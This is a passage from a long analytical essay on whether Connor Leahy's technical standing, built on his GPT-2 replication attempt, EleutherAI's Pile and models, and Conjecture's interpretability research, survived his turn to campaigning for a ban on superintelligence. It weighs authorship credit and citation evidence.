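# Whether technical credibility survives a turn from building AI models to campaigning against AI risk

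## The question, the people and what would count as an answer

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn from data, and nearly all of today's AI is built with it. Its researchers judge one another partly by credentials, such as a doctorate, a faculty post or a job at one of the few laboratories that train the largest systems, and partly by work they can inspect. When someone releases a model, a dataset or a piece of code, other researchers can test whether it does what its maker claimed. Technical credibility is the standing a person gains from such work. Around 2020, a few people without the usual credentials gained a good deal of it by building open language models. A smaller number of them later ran AI safety companies and then campaigned for governments to pause or ban the most advanced AI.

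Connor Leahy moved from building AI models to campaigning against AI risk. He co-founded the open research group EleutherAI, ran the safety company Conjecture, and now works for the campaign group ControlAI. Did machine learning researchers keep crediting the earlier work of people like him, or did they start to see those people as activists?

### How an outsider earns standing

A language model is a program that learns to continue text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, which learned some ability to answer questions, summarise and translate just from training to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI feared malicious uses, so it withheld the full model and released a much smaller one.

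An outsider who could rebuild GPT-2 from the published description would therefore have something other researchers wanted and could not get, and they could test it for themselves. A rebuilt model counts as a replication only if it performs as well as the original. Leahy tried to rebuild GPT-2 that year. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) he introduced himself as "just a humble CS undergrad student with no funding", studying at the Technical University of Munich. One of his smaller models was slightly larger than OpenAI's 345-million-parameter version (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts), and he could fairly call it the largest GPT-2 model then open to the public. He promised to release a full-size copy, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. People did, and in a follow-up, *Addendum* (2019), he announced that he would not release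 the model. He also conceded that it was much less useful for generating text than the original.

So the full-size model was not strictly a replication, but the work on it was still useful. According to EleutherAI's light-hearted history of its first year, which Leahy co-wrote in 2021, he still had generous access to Google's specialised AI chips from his "GPT-2 misadventures", and the new group trained its first models on them. *OpenGPT-2*, also from 2019, reports that two other outsiders, master's students with no experience in language modelling, reproduced many of the GPT-2 results. They took this as a sign that a great many people could do the same. If they were right, the feat is weaker evidence of any one person's ability.

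EleutherAI took the same route with many more people. Its early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022). They worked on Discord, a chat platform, and kept almost all discussion open and searchable, so outsiders could examine both the finished models and the arguments and failed runs that led to them. Phang and colleagues say they saw people with little computer science and no research background lead projects within weeks, though this is the group's account of itself. Even when the work is open and anyone can test a model, the test doesn't show which of its many authors made it good.

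### Alignment labs and campaigns

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than any that exist yet. EleutherAI's members discussed it from the start, and the group's 2021 history calls it one of the most important problems of their lifetime. Conjecture, a for-profit startup in London whose stated purpose was alignment research, drew its founders and first staff mostly from EleutherAI. Its announcement in April 2022 listed Andrej Karpathy, a well-known machine learning researcher, among its backers. One reader of the announcement called EleutherAI's GPT-J and GPT-Neo models "quite awesome". The investment and the compliment are weak evidence of technical credibility, but both date from before any campaign, and evidence from that period is scarce.

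The campaigns have asked for two things: a pause and a ban on superintelligence. A pause is a temporary halt to training systems above some level of capability. The best-known request for one is the open letter that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. A ban on superintelligence would be a standing legal prohibition on AI far more capable than humans. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of its campaign, calls for one.

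In September 2026 both demands reached the US Congress in a single bill, which Bernie Sanders's Senate office announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced development until a new federal agency has written safety rules, and imprison people who break either the ban or the pause for up to 20 years. It has little chance in the present Congress, but support for a ban now extends to people inside AI companies. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, names a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group and a software engineer at Google DeepMind among the bill's supporters.

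### Leahy's path

- **2019.** Leahy, still an undergraduate, trains his version of GPT-2 and decides against releasing it.
- **July 2020.** With Sid Black and Leo Gao he founds EleutherAI, which over the next two years releases a large text dataset and a series of open models.
- **March 2022.** With Black and Gabriel Alfour he founds Conjecture, and becomes its chief executive. The public announcement follows in April.
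- **March 2023.** EleutherAI becomes a nonprofit institute. EleutherAI's *The View from 30,000 Feet* names Leahy to its board beside Colin Raffel, an academic at the University of North Carolina. In the same month he signs the pause letter.
- **November 2023.** He speaks at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain, having joined ControlAI's push for a pause.
- **February 2024.** Leahy (2024), in *Conjecture*, a note on the company's second birthday, reports growth from 7 people to 20. Among its activities he lists building language models and advising politicians.
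- **March 2026.** He announces that Conjecture is closing and that he is joining ControlAI to direct its work in the United States.

For about three years he was both a builder and a campaigner, at least on paper, so no single day marks his move from one to the other.

### Who belongs to the group

Four tests pick out the people whose histories bear on the question.

1. The person did technical work before campaigning. Otherwise there is no earlier standing to lose.
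2. The person had no conventional credentials when that work appeared: no doctorate, no faculty post, no research job at a leading laboratory. A professor who campaigns still has the chair and the students, and these hold up a reputation whatever colleagues think of the campaign. An outsider has the technical record (the models, datasets, code and papers) and not much else.
3. The person spent a period at a startup alignment lab.
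4. The person campaigned in public for a pause or a ban. Signing a letter is thin evidence of this. Running or fronting a campaign is plainly enough.

Leahy passes all four tests. The third introduces a rival explanation. If researchers thought less of someone after a few years at such a lab, the reason might be the lab's output rather than the campaign. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an anonymous post from June 2023, criticized Conjecture while Leahy was still running it. Dropping the third test would bring in more people, but they would have a different history.

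The fourth test also covers a wide range of behaviour. Advocacy means recommending policies through ordinary channels such as interviews, articles and briefings; activism means rallies, organised campaigns and civil disobedience. ControlAI's profile page, *Connor Leahy*, lists television appearances and briefings to the governments of five countries, including the United States, Britain and Canada. Each of these is advocacy on its own, but they also serve an organised campaign for a ban. A researcher who calls him an activist may be thinking more of his employer than of his own activities.

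### What a researcher may credit

"Credibility" runs together three things that a researcher can grant or withhold separately.

The old work is the easiest to assess because it doesn't change. A model that ran well in 2022 runs just as well after one of its authors calls for a ban, and a researcher can use it every day without having any opinion of that author.

Present competence, by contrast, is the ability to follow, judge and do technical work at the current state of the field, and it takes continued work to maintain. Someone who trained large models in 2021 may or may not understand how labs train them in 2026, and their old papers are weak evidence either way.

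Another question is whether the person judges risk well, which means making sound forecasts and proposing sensible policies. Skill at training models helps with some of this, but it doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe is or whether a ban could be enforced, and specialists with excellent records disagree about both.

Public introductions tend to move from one kind of credibility to another without distinguishing them. ControlAI's profile of Leahy starts with EleutherAI and Conjecture, moves on to his policy work, and describes him as a leading expert on risk from advanced AI. A reader can accept the account of EleutherAI and still doubt that he is a leading expert on risk. A researcher may also fully share his fears but think little of his engineering.

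Disagreement with a campaigner counts as a loss of standing only if it is new or extends to the campaigner's competence or earlier work. A researcher who says in 2026 that Leahy is wrong about extinction may have thought the same in 2020 while happily using EleutherAI's models, so the criticism alone doesn't show that Leahy has lost standing.

### Four possible outcomes

Taken together, the objects of credit allow four outcomes that differ in ways someone could observe.

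| Outcome | Credit for the old work | Credit for present competence | Hearing for views on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing intact | High before and after | High before and after | A colleague's view, right or wrong |
| Work credited, person reclassified | High before and after | Lower after | A campaigner's view |
| Work marked down in retrospect | High before, lower after | Lower after | Little |
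| Standing never secure | Low or contested throughout | Low or contested throughout | Much the same as before the campaign |

If a campaigner's technical credibility has survived, researchers should still treat the campaigner as a peer on technical questions. They would invite the campaigner to review papers or give technical talks, and they would answer his or her technical claims with technical objections. A friendly mention on a former institution's website is much weaker evidence. EleutherAI's site still names Leahy first among its three founders, but an institution would credit almost any founder who had not left in disgrace.

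Reclassification means that researchers come to describe someone as an activist rather than a fellow researcher, whatever they think of the person's earlier work. The key evidence would be a single speaker who praises the models while treating the person who built them as a political figure. Continued use of the models is equally consistent with reclassification and with intact standing, so use alone cannot distinguish between them.

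The work has been marked down in retrospect only if opinion of it fell after the campaign began and no new technical fact explains the fall. An example would be someone who called a model impressive in 2021 but in 2025 called it a mere copy, or its author a mere organiser. In 2024 reporters found the subtitles of more than 170,000 YouTube videos in the Pile, EleutherAI's dataset, and critics accused the group of theft. That criticism does not count, because it would have been just as strong if none of the dataset's authors had campaigned against AI risk.

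The argument that a person's technical standing was never secure depends on evidence from before the campaign. Doubts about their contribution, voiced at that time by people in a position to know, would support it. So would signs that researchers knew the models well but hardly knew the author's name. Someone who had no standing could not lose it by campaigning, and a hostile remark from 2025 would then only repeat an old opinion more forcefully.

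### A penalty, or an old record fading

People who start campaigning usually stop publishing, and a research record in machine learning goes out of date quickly. The main difficulty is therefore separating the penalty for campaigning, which is the standing a person loses because of the campaign, from fading, which is the standing they would have lost anyway by no longer publishing.

A technical achievement can stop being impressive very quickly. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes figures from Karpathy on the cost of training a model of GPT-2's quality. It was about $43,000 in 2019. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a better model than the original in about three hours, on one machine with eight processors, for roughly $73. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years. Leahy attempted to build such a model as a student, with chips on loan from Google, and a young researcher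 in 2026 could be unimpressed by that without knowing that he campaigns. EleutherAI's site similarly describes GPT-NeoX-20B as having been the largest open-source language model in the world "for a time".

Leahy also began publishing less because of a company policy that predated the campaign. In April 2022, eleven months before the pause letter, Conjecture announced an infohazard policy, a rule limiting who may see research that could do harm if it spread. Under the policy, the company would disclose nothing by default. Leahy explained in the comments that information cannot be retracted once it is released, and that the company would not release its models either, except case by case. However good the reasons, the policy prevented him from building his reputation through public work, as he had before, since researchers cannot credit work they never see. The newest articles on Conjecture's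 *Our Story* page date from 2024, and one of those is the transcript of a 2022 conversation.

In principle the way to separate the two effects is a subtraction:

penalty = (campaigner's loss of standing) − (loss of a comparable colleague who went quiet but did not campaign)

It is hard to find a suitable colleague to compare with a campaigner. Co-authors who stayed in research are the obvious candidates because they share the same old papers, but most of them keep publishing. Comparing a campaigner with them overstates the penalty for campaigning, because it includes all the credibility lost by no longer publishing. Timing helps only a little. Credibility lost by not publishing should fade gradually, and a penalty for campaigning should appear when the campaign starts, but Leahy's campaign developed in stages between 2023 and 2026, while his field was changing faster than ever.

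The other problem is that very few people have passed all four tests. This makes it hard to tell the effect of campaigning from the effect of individual circumstances, such as Connor Leahy's manner in public, how he ran his company and whom he had annoyed by 2023.

The laboratory employees who endorsed the Sanders bill are a contrasting case because they have publicly supported a ban and kept their technical jobs. If their colleagues still treat them as engineers and researchers, that would suggest that credibility suffers more from no longer producing technical work than from holding the opinion. The evidence would be weak, though, because signing a statement is a much smaller step than running a national campaign, and a job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind is a credential that an outsider lacks.

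## What the technical work was and who did it

Leahy's 2019 attempt to reproduce GPT-2 is the only large piece of engineering in his technical record that he did more or less alone. It is therefore the best evidence of his own ability at the time, and the model it produced was poor.

### The GPT-2 attempt

OpenAI had described GPT-2 in a paper but did not release the training code or the training text, so Leahy had to produce both. He followed OpenAI's description and collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, starting from another programmer's download script. His training code ran on ordinary graphics processors and on TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* puts the whole project at about 200 hours of work and 600 to 800 euros. The full-size model took around a week to train, with interruptions, on a cluster that Leahy said was more powerful than OpenAI's.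 He had never before used TPUs or transformers, the type of neural network used in GPT-2.

Leahy's training method was partly guesswork, and any of three choices could have hurt the model. He wasn't sure of OpenAI's learning rate schedule, which sets how large a correction the model makes at each stage of training. He also had to change the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. The standard choice, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, or about three billion extra numbers for a model of this size, which did not fit in his TPUs' memory. He used Adafactor instead, which stores a compressed summary. Finally, he favored long documents in the training text: 70 percent of the time, the program accepted only texts of at least 512 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads).

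The bigger trouble was that he did not know it had been hurt. Researchers test a language model on text it has not seen, and the usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 40 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely words, so lower is better. Leahy saw little reason to hold text back for testing and trained on all of his long documents. In *Addendum*, his correction, he admits that he mixed training and evaluation data, that his metric code was flawed and that he used metrics whose mathematics he did not understand.

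Mixing training text into the test makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 40 on new text but only 2 on passages it has memorised. If a fifth of the test consists of memorised passages, the measured perplexity is 40^0.8 × 2^0.2, or about 22. If half of it does, the measured perplexity is about 9. A better model that scored 30 on entirely new text would look worse in both cases. Real models usually remember less of their training text than this, so the distortion is smaller. Leahy did not say how much of his error came from the mixing and how much from the code.

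The text samples he published were also flawed, because they came from a copy of the model saved about halfway through training and so did not show how the finished model performed.

Leahy posted the original claim on 6 June 2019 and the correction on 13 June. In between, OpenAI helped him compare the two models on three standard tests: WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles), LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) and the Penn Treebank (mostly old newspaper text). The first and last rows below show the perplexities from his correction. The middle row shows the figures OpenAI had published for its smallest GPT-2.

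| Model | Parameters | WikiText2 | LAMBADA | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's full GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 18.67 | 8.63 | 36.51 |
| OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 | 117 million | 29.41 | 35.13 | 65.85 |
| Leahy's model | 1.5 billion | 43.79 | 109.47 | 202.29 |

Leahy's model had about thirteen times as many parameters as OpenAI's smallest and did worse on all three tests. Leahy himself wrote that he doubted its text generation was even as dangerous as the small model's.

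Failing to match OpenAI's figures on these tests is not in itself a sign of poor work. *Reproducing GPT2 125M* (2025) describes a rebuild of the smallest GPT-2 with modern tools. The rebuild matched the original on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending to a passage, but could not reproduce the results on LAMBADA or WikiText. These scores depend partly on how the test text is cleaned up first, but OpenAI's own clean-up improved perplexity by only 2.5 to 5 points, which can't explain a gap of 166 points on the Penn Treebank. The two students behind *OpenGPT-2* also showed later in 2019 that outsiders could do better.

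In the correction, Leahy said he believed he had found the faults in his setup and that they were easy to fix, but apparently they weren't. According to the notes to his code, reproduced by the software directory Ecosyste.ms, he never matched the original's performance, did not know why, and could not find a bug that would explain it. After OpenAI released the full GPT-2, he also released his own full-size model, which he called "inferior".

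Leahy taught himself to run very large training jobs on unfamiliar hardware, mostly in two months, which most undergraduates in 2019 could not have done. He was careless about measurement, a large part of machine learning research, and he announced a result before he had tested it. Within a week of the claim, he also published the numbers that made him look worst. Critics of Conjecture later brought up the claim against him, and a fair reading has to include the correction.

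### EleutherAI's dataset and models

In 2020, EleutherAI set out to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT-2. Outsiders could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's service. EleutherAI never built a model that size, but in about fourteen months it released a large dataset and a series of models that anyone could download.

| Release | Date | Size | Purpose | Leahy's place in the credits |
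|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | December 2020 | Over 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources | Varied training text for large language models | Last of 12 authors |
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters | First open models in the style of GPT-3 | Fourth of 5 authors |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion parameters | A stronger open model, built on new code | Not an author |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion parameters | A model large enough for outside research on how such systems behave | One of 17 authors |

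The paper on the Pile lists exactly what each author did. Leo Gao led the project, wrote the main code and ran the evaluations. Stella Biderman led the data analysis and coordinated the work. Sid Black wrote code for training and evaluating models and processed the text from YouTube, Stack Exchange and GitHub. Most of the others handled one or more sources or part of the analysis. Leahy's one-line entry credits him with the discussion of what the dataset meant for alignment and with the model training code.

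The paper on the data needed training code because the convincing way to test training text is to train a model on it. The group compared models trained on the Pile with models of the same size trained on ordinary web crawls. Leahy's work on that code was real engineering, and the statement also credits Black and Gao with work on training code.

Of the released models, GPT-Neo is probably the one Leahy has the strongest claim to have helped engineer. Its citation lists Black, Gao, Phil Wang, Leahy and Biderman, in that order, without describing what each of them did. The group got its TPU access through Leahy, which was an important contribution because the group had no money, but an author list doesn't show it.

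The citation for GPT-J-6B names only Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki. Wang wrote the code, in a new codebase separate from GPT-Neo's, and ran the training. Komatsuzaki proposed the project and advised on it. The model was the largest open one in the style of GPT-3 when it came out, and Leahy, the best-known member of the group, got some of the credit. The podcast The Jim Rutt Show interviewed him in July 2021, a month after the release, and the notes for the episode, *Currents 038*, describe a conversation about "his new GPT-J model". The wording is the programme's, and there's no sign that Leahy claimed to have built the model, but a listener could easily have come away believing that he had.

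Leahy is listed eighth of seventeen authors on the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, but his position doesn't show how much he contributed, because the names after the first three are in alphabetical order. The paper's contribution statement names Black as lead developer and Biderman as lead scientist, credits them and a few others with the training infrastructure, and lists Leahy among the people who wrote about alignment. This suggests he did little of the engineering on the largest model EleutherAI released while he was one of its leaders.

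Author lists undercount the work of starting a group, keeping volunteers interested, finding hardware and deciding what the models are for. Leahy did much of this for EleutherAI. *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a web page that condenses his interviews and writings, gives his reasons for the releases: researchers outside the big laboratories, including safety researchers, needed large models to study, and EleutherAI would not automatically release anything it thought too dangerous. A researcher can value all this highly without regarding it as evidence that Leahy could design a training run.

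### Conjecture's research

Conjecture published much more in its first year than it has since. Its *Latest Articles* lists 40 pieces, 32 of which had appeared by the end of February 2023, the month before the pause letter. Only one of the eight later pieces, from May 2023, is a technical study of how neural networks work internally. Most of the rest are policy proposals, a staff survey and articles about the company or its discussions.

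The infohazard policy makes this list hard to interpret. The policy, which the company published in July 2022, bound every employee and classed projects as secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about the secret ones. Leahy has said that EleutherAI also delayed or withheld some discoveries, so neither organisation made public everything its people knew.

Much of what did appear was interpretability research, which studies how a trained network computes its outputs. A network is made of simple units called neurons. Knowing what each neuron responds to is often not enough to understand the network, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and car bonnets. In three of its projects, Conjecture tried to find better units of description.

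The polytope lens came first, in September 2022. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line. For example, a tiny network might have one input x and two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), and output the first minus twice the second. Below 0, both neurons are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on and the output is x. Above 1, both are on and the output is 2 − x. The output follows a straight line within each stretch, and the pattern of on and off neurons determines which line. With many inputs, the stretches become many-sided regions called polytopes, and a large network has an enormous number of them.

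Conjecture's idea was to describe a network by these regions. Two inputs in the same region go through the same calculation, so there is better reason to think the network represents them as the same thing than if they merely activated the same neuron. The team found less polysemanticity in the regions than in neurons. Two problems with the approach are that most language models use smoother neurons, for which the regions are only an approximation, and that the number of regions is very large. The paper has eleven authors, with Black and Lee Sharkey listed first and Leahy last, the position that usually goes to the head of a laboratory.

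Beren Millidge and Black tried something simpler in November 2022. A network stores what it has learned in weight matrices, large tables of numbers that turn one list of activity into another. Singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, splits any such matrix W into a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern in the input (v) and writes another into the output (u), with a strength σ. Millidge and Black took matrices from GPT models, converted the patterns into scores for every token in the model's vocabulary, and looked at which tokens scored highest. Many of the lists had an obvious common subject. The method is attractive because it needs only the weights and doesn't require running the model on any text. Its weakness is that a person decides whether the words in a list share a subject, and people see themes easily. A coherent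 list also doesn't prove that the model uses the pattern as the words suggest.

The third project was an interim report on sparse autoencoders, which Sharkey, Dan Braun and Millidge published in December 2022. It took up a suggestion from researchers at Anthropic, a leading AI company, that networks hold features in superposition. That means that a network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each one a direction that overlaps a little with the others. It works as long as few features are active at once, and it would explain why single neurons look so muddled. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It is a small second network that takes in the first one's activity x, turns it into a longer list of candidate features h, and rebuilds x from them. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

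loss = (error in rebuilding x)² + α × (sum of the sizes of h)

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second, weighted by α, penalizes every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each piece of activity from only a few.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tested this on artificial data generated from features they had chosen, so they could check the results against the true features. To their surprise, the very simple method recovered them. This is stronger evidence than a list of words that seem to belong together, but the artificial data satisfied the assumption that features are sparse, and a real network may not. Later interpretability researchers made heavy use of sparse autoencoders, so this short report is arguably the most important thing Conjecture published.

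Some of the work was conceptual rather than mathematical. "Simulators", a September 2022 essay by a staff member who wrote as janus, proposed thinking of models like GPT-3 as simulators. Such a model learns to continue any text, so it can write as a liar, a physicist or a helpful assistant depending on how the text begins. According to the essay, asking what the model itself wants is a mistake, like asking what the laws of physics want, because the goals belong to the characters it simulates. Readers who accept this will look for danger in the characters as well as in the model. But the essay offers a vocabulary more than a result, and it is hard to say what observation would prove it wrong.

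In a later post, janus attributed the narrow and repetitive answers of one OpenAI model to training on human ratings. Janus then learned from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained the model in the way the post assumed, and added a correction at the top. The error invalidated the post's explanation but not its observations.

The company changed direction in February 2023, when Leahy and Gabriel Alfour announced cognitive emulation, a plan to build AI whose limits people could predict, without first solving how to give a very capable system good goals. The method was to break a task into small steps like those a person would take, carry out each step with a language model or ordinary software, and record how each result came about. A user could then check the reasoning, and the system should do nothing that a human reasoning in the same steps could not. *Critiques of prominent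 AI safety labs* compares this with process-based supervision, in which trainers reward a model for sound steps and not just the right final answer.

According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, Leahy himself pointed out the plan's limits. A bounded system would still carry out a harmful request, and someone could remove the bounds or run the system in an endless loop. The larger problem for his technical standing is that cognitive emulation remained a research programme. Conjecture described its own language models as the foundation for it, but researchers outside the company had nothing like GPT-NeoX-20B to download and try.

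### Conjecture's verdicts on itself

In November 2022, eight months after the founding, Leahy, Black, Alfour and their colleague Chris Scammell published a highly critical retrospective on the company. They wrote that most of its efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They judged the polytope work to have negligible practical use because it did not let anyone do anything new with a network. "Simulators" had been popular, but experienced alignment researchers who already had their own intuitions about such models did not find it helpful. They thought the company had spent too long polishing both projects, and that spending some months making its research easy for funders to appreciate had slowed the work down.

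Refine, a programme for five independent researchers, got a similar verdict. It had helped people enter the field but had not produced the radically different research agendas it aimed for, and Conjecture decided not to run it again. Many organisations had praised the infohazard policy, but none had publicly adopted a similar one. The four were proud only of their software for running large models, which they thought was as good as that of many large industry laboratories. Nobody outside could check this, and the four themselves described the software as a means to an end, not as progress on alignment.

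This is not a simple admission of failure, partly because the four were asking whether the work had made catastrophe less likely. Nearly all published machine learning research would fail that test. A reviewer at an academic conference would ask whether the polytope paper was new and correct, which is a much easier standard to meet.

The retrospective, the harshest published judgement of Conjecture's interpretability work, also came just before that work's best results. It appeared on 23 November, the study of weight matrices followed five days later, and the sparse autoencoder report came out on 13 December. The retrospective does say that the interpretability team had learned more in the past two months than in the previous six and was writing up several findings. It is therefore too early to be quoted as the company's final opinion of its own research.

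Leahy later assessed his company in "Conjecture: A Retrospective", from March 2026. According to the summary in *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, he founded Conjecture partly because a group of volunteers could not keep up long-term safety research, and the company tried several technical approaches before settling on cognitive emulation. In 2025 a shortage of funding and commercial competition pushed it towards selling products, and it closed after that. Leahy concluded that technical progress was not enough without institutions able to govern it. This account is secondhand, so its details may be unreliable, but it describes a research agenda that ran out of money before anyone had shown that it worked, and it includes no claim that cognitive emulation succeeded.

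If the summary is right, Leahy had already been campaigning for years when the company's technical work ended, at least partly for commercial reasons. That would mean he did not abandon a thriving research company to campaign.

### Whose work it was

The GPT-2 code and models, including their faults, are plainly Leahy's own work, as is the alignment section of the Pile paper. He and Alfour developed cognitive emulation. He also contributed to GPT-Neo and the training code for the Pile, though how much has not been measured, and to the alignment discussion of GPT-NeoX-20B. Black, Biderman and the colleagues who built the training system with them did most of that model's engineering. Wang and Komatsuzaki built GPT-J-6B. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge wrote the sparse autoencoder report, Millidge and Black wrote the weight-matrix study, and janus wrote "Simulators".

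He also co-founded both organisations, and most of this work might not have happened without them. That is a substantial achievement, perhaps a rarer one than being a good engineer. It is evidence that he chose people and projects well, but weaker evidence that he could have done the technical work himself.

Black co-founded the same two organisations as Leahy, led the development of the largest model and co-wrote two of Conjecture's three main interpretability projects, but he is much less well known to the public. If standing depended on the technical record alone, his would be higher than Leahy's.

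Mistaken credit makes it harder to tell whether campaigning has damaged someone's technical reputation. A researcher who admired Leahy in 2021 for making GPT-J, and learned some years later that someone else had written it, would have good reason to think less of him as an engineer. If the researcher learned this after March 2023, the change of opinion would look just like a punishment for campaigning.

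## Whether later research kept citing and using the work

By convention, researchers cite the paper that introduced any dataset or model they use, so citations are a public record of who kept using EleutherAI's work after Leahy began campaigning. They are much less informative about Leahy himself. In running text, researchers cite *The Pile* as "Gao et al." (2021) and *GPT-NeoX-20B* as "Black et al." (2022). Leahy is well down both author lists, so readers would see his name only in the bibliography, and many bibliographies shorten long lists.

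### Citation counts

The available citation totals are rough. Rankless' *Leo Gao*, a profile built on the open bibliographic database OpenAlex, listed 235 citations for GPT-NeoX-20B and 215 for GPT-Neo in May 2026. Of the works counted here, GPT-Neo is the closest to Leahy's own engineering. Awesome LLM Papers, an online catalogue of research on language models, listed 454 citations for *The Pile* in July 2025 and 467 in October. The true totals are probably much higher. Rankless lists about 2,500 citations for Gao but assigns only 469 of them to particular papers, and *The Pile* isn't among those papers.

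A citation total can't show whether citations fell after the pause letter of March 2023, but it can make it unlikely that they nearly stopped. GPT-NeoX-20B had been public for 13 months when the letter appeared, and 38 more had passed by May 2026. At a constant rate, about three quarters of its 235 citations would date from after the letter. For nearly all of them to be older, the paper would have had to collect some 200 citations in its first year and then almost none, which would be odd while research on language models was growing so fast.

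Judging by the two figures for the Pile, its citations may have slowed. It gained thirteen in about three months, or a little over four a month, compared with an average of more than eight a month between January 2021 and July 2025. If the catalogue updates its counts promptly, which is uncertain, the Pile was gaining citations at about half its earlier rate. But an average over four and a half years doesn't show when the rate dropped, and the campaign is only one of several things that could have caused the drop.

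Citations of EleutherAI's resources could well have fallen even without any campaigning against AI risk. According to EleutherAI's longer history of its second year, GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely available language model in the world in February 2022 but was in a three-way tie for sixth by the end of that year, so it had lost its main attraction before the pause letter existed. Some people also thought poorly of the model because of an error. A bug in the code that merged the model's pieces hurt its performance, so EleutherAI's first announcement reported that it did worse than a smaller rival on some standard tests. The group corrected the figures in its paper but still got questions about the disappointing results.

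The Pile also ran into legal trouble in August 2023, when an anti-piracy group forced Books3, its large collection of books, offline. EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which introduces a successor made of openly licensed text, reports that companies have disclosed much less about their training data since 2023 and that researchers at some of them blame lawsuits. Citation counts therefore miss any company that trains on the Pile without disclosing it.

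GPT-J-6B offers a way around part of this. It came from the same group and learned from the same dataset, but Leahy isn't one of its authors. If researchers had avoided citing his work because of his campaign, GPT-NeoX-20B should have lost more ground than GPT-J-6B did:

effect of the campaign ≈ (% change in citations to GPT-NeoX-20B) − (% change in citations to GPT-J-6B)

If yearly citations to both models had fallen by 60 percent between 2022 and 2025, there would be no difference for the campaign to explain. If citations to GPT-J-6B had fallen by only 40 percent, the campaign might explain the 20-point difference, but so might the models' different ages and sizes. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, and it would be imperfect because some people wrongly credit Leahy with GPT-J-6B.

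### Research that used the work

Large companies were training on the Pile well before the pause letter. The *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) lists projects that used parts of the dataset, including one at Anthropic and a joint one by Microsoft and Nvidia. Black and colleagues add Jurassic-1, a large commercial model from AI21 Labs, and say its makers confirmed this to them privately.

Academic researchers wanted the models mainly because they could examine and change their internals. Biderman said in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, her statement to a US Senate forum on AI in late 2023, that hundreds of researchers had used EleutherAI's models to study how language models behave. One of the papers she linked to is the 2022 study known as ROME, in which Kevin Meng and colleagues worked out which part of a model stores a given fact and then changed the fact with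 a small edit to the weights there. An edited model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They tested the method on GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B, but nobody outside OpenAI could have used it on GPT-3 because it requires access to the weights.

Research published after March 2023 is more relevant here:

- *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) took the Pile and C4, another large public dataset, removed documents with various filters, trained a model on what was left, and measured the effect on its abilities. It appeared in May 2023, so much of the work must have predated the letter.
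- *Beyond Scale* (2023), from June, proposed a measure of how varied a dataset is and applied it to the Pile as a whole and to six of its parts.
- *Dated Data* (2024) studied how recent a model's knowledge really is, and treated the Pile as one of three major sources of training text. It helped that the contents were documented in detail. The Pile's copy of Wikipedia, for instance, dates from March 2020 and counts three times in the mix.

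When the last of these appeared, Leahy had been calling for a pause for about a year.

EleutherAI is the most persistent user of its own old work. In December 2022, it released Pythia, a family of language models trained on the Pile, for studying how models change during training. Black and colleagues had already saved copies of GPT-NeoX-20B every 1,000 steps for this purpose, but EleutherAI's history records no serious requests for them, whereas two papers had cited Pythia within a week. PolyPythias, a 2025 follow-up listed in the computer science bibliography DBLP, examines fifty such training runs. In December 2026, EleutherAI still presents Pythia and the GPT-NeoX training software as infrastructure that the field relies on. Phang and colleagues credit that software to Leahy and fifteen others. EleutherAI also reports more than 100 million downloads of its models, but that figure includes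 many models Leahy had no part in, and a download may just be a program fetching the same file again.

All this shows only that researchers didn't shun the work. Anyone who trains on the Pile has to cite it, and people choose a dataset because it is large, free and well documented.

### From Conjecture's report to later interpretability research

Citing an early idea is more of a choice, because an author can usually cite a later and better paper instead. Conjecture's 2022 report on sparse autoencoders is therefore a more sensitive test. It was interim and had no formal peer review, and by the time other groups had developed the method further, the company's chief executive was campaigning for a pause. Authors who wanted to avoid any association with Conjecture could have left the report out with little risk of complaint.

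Two papers from the autumn of 2023 did most to develop the method. In "Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models", Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues moved from Conjecture's artificial data to real language models and got features easier to interpret than those from competing methods. A few weeks later, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published "Towards Monosemanticity". They split a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences.

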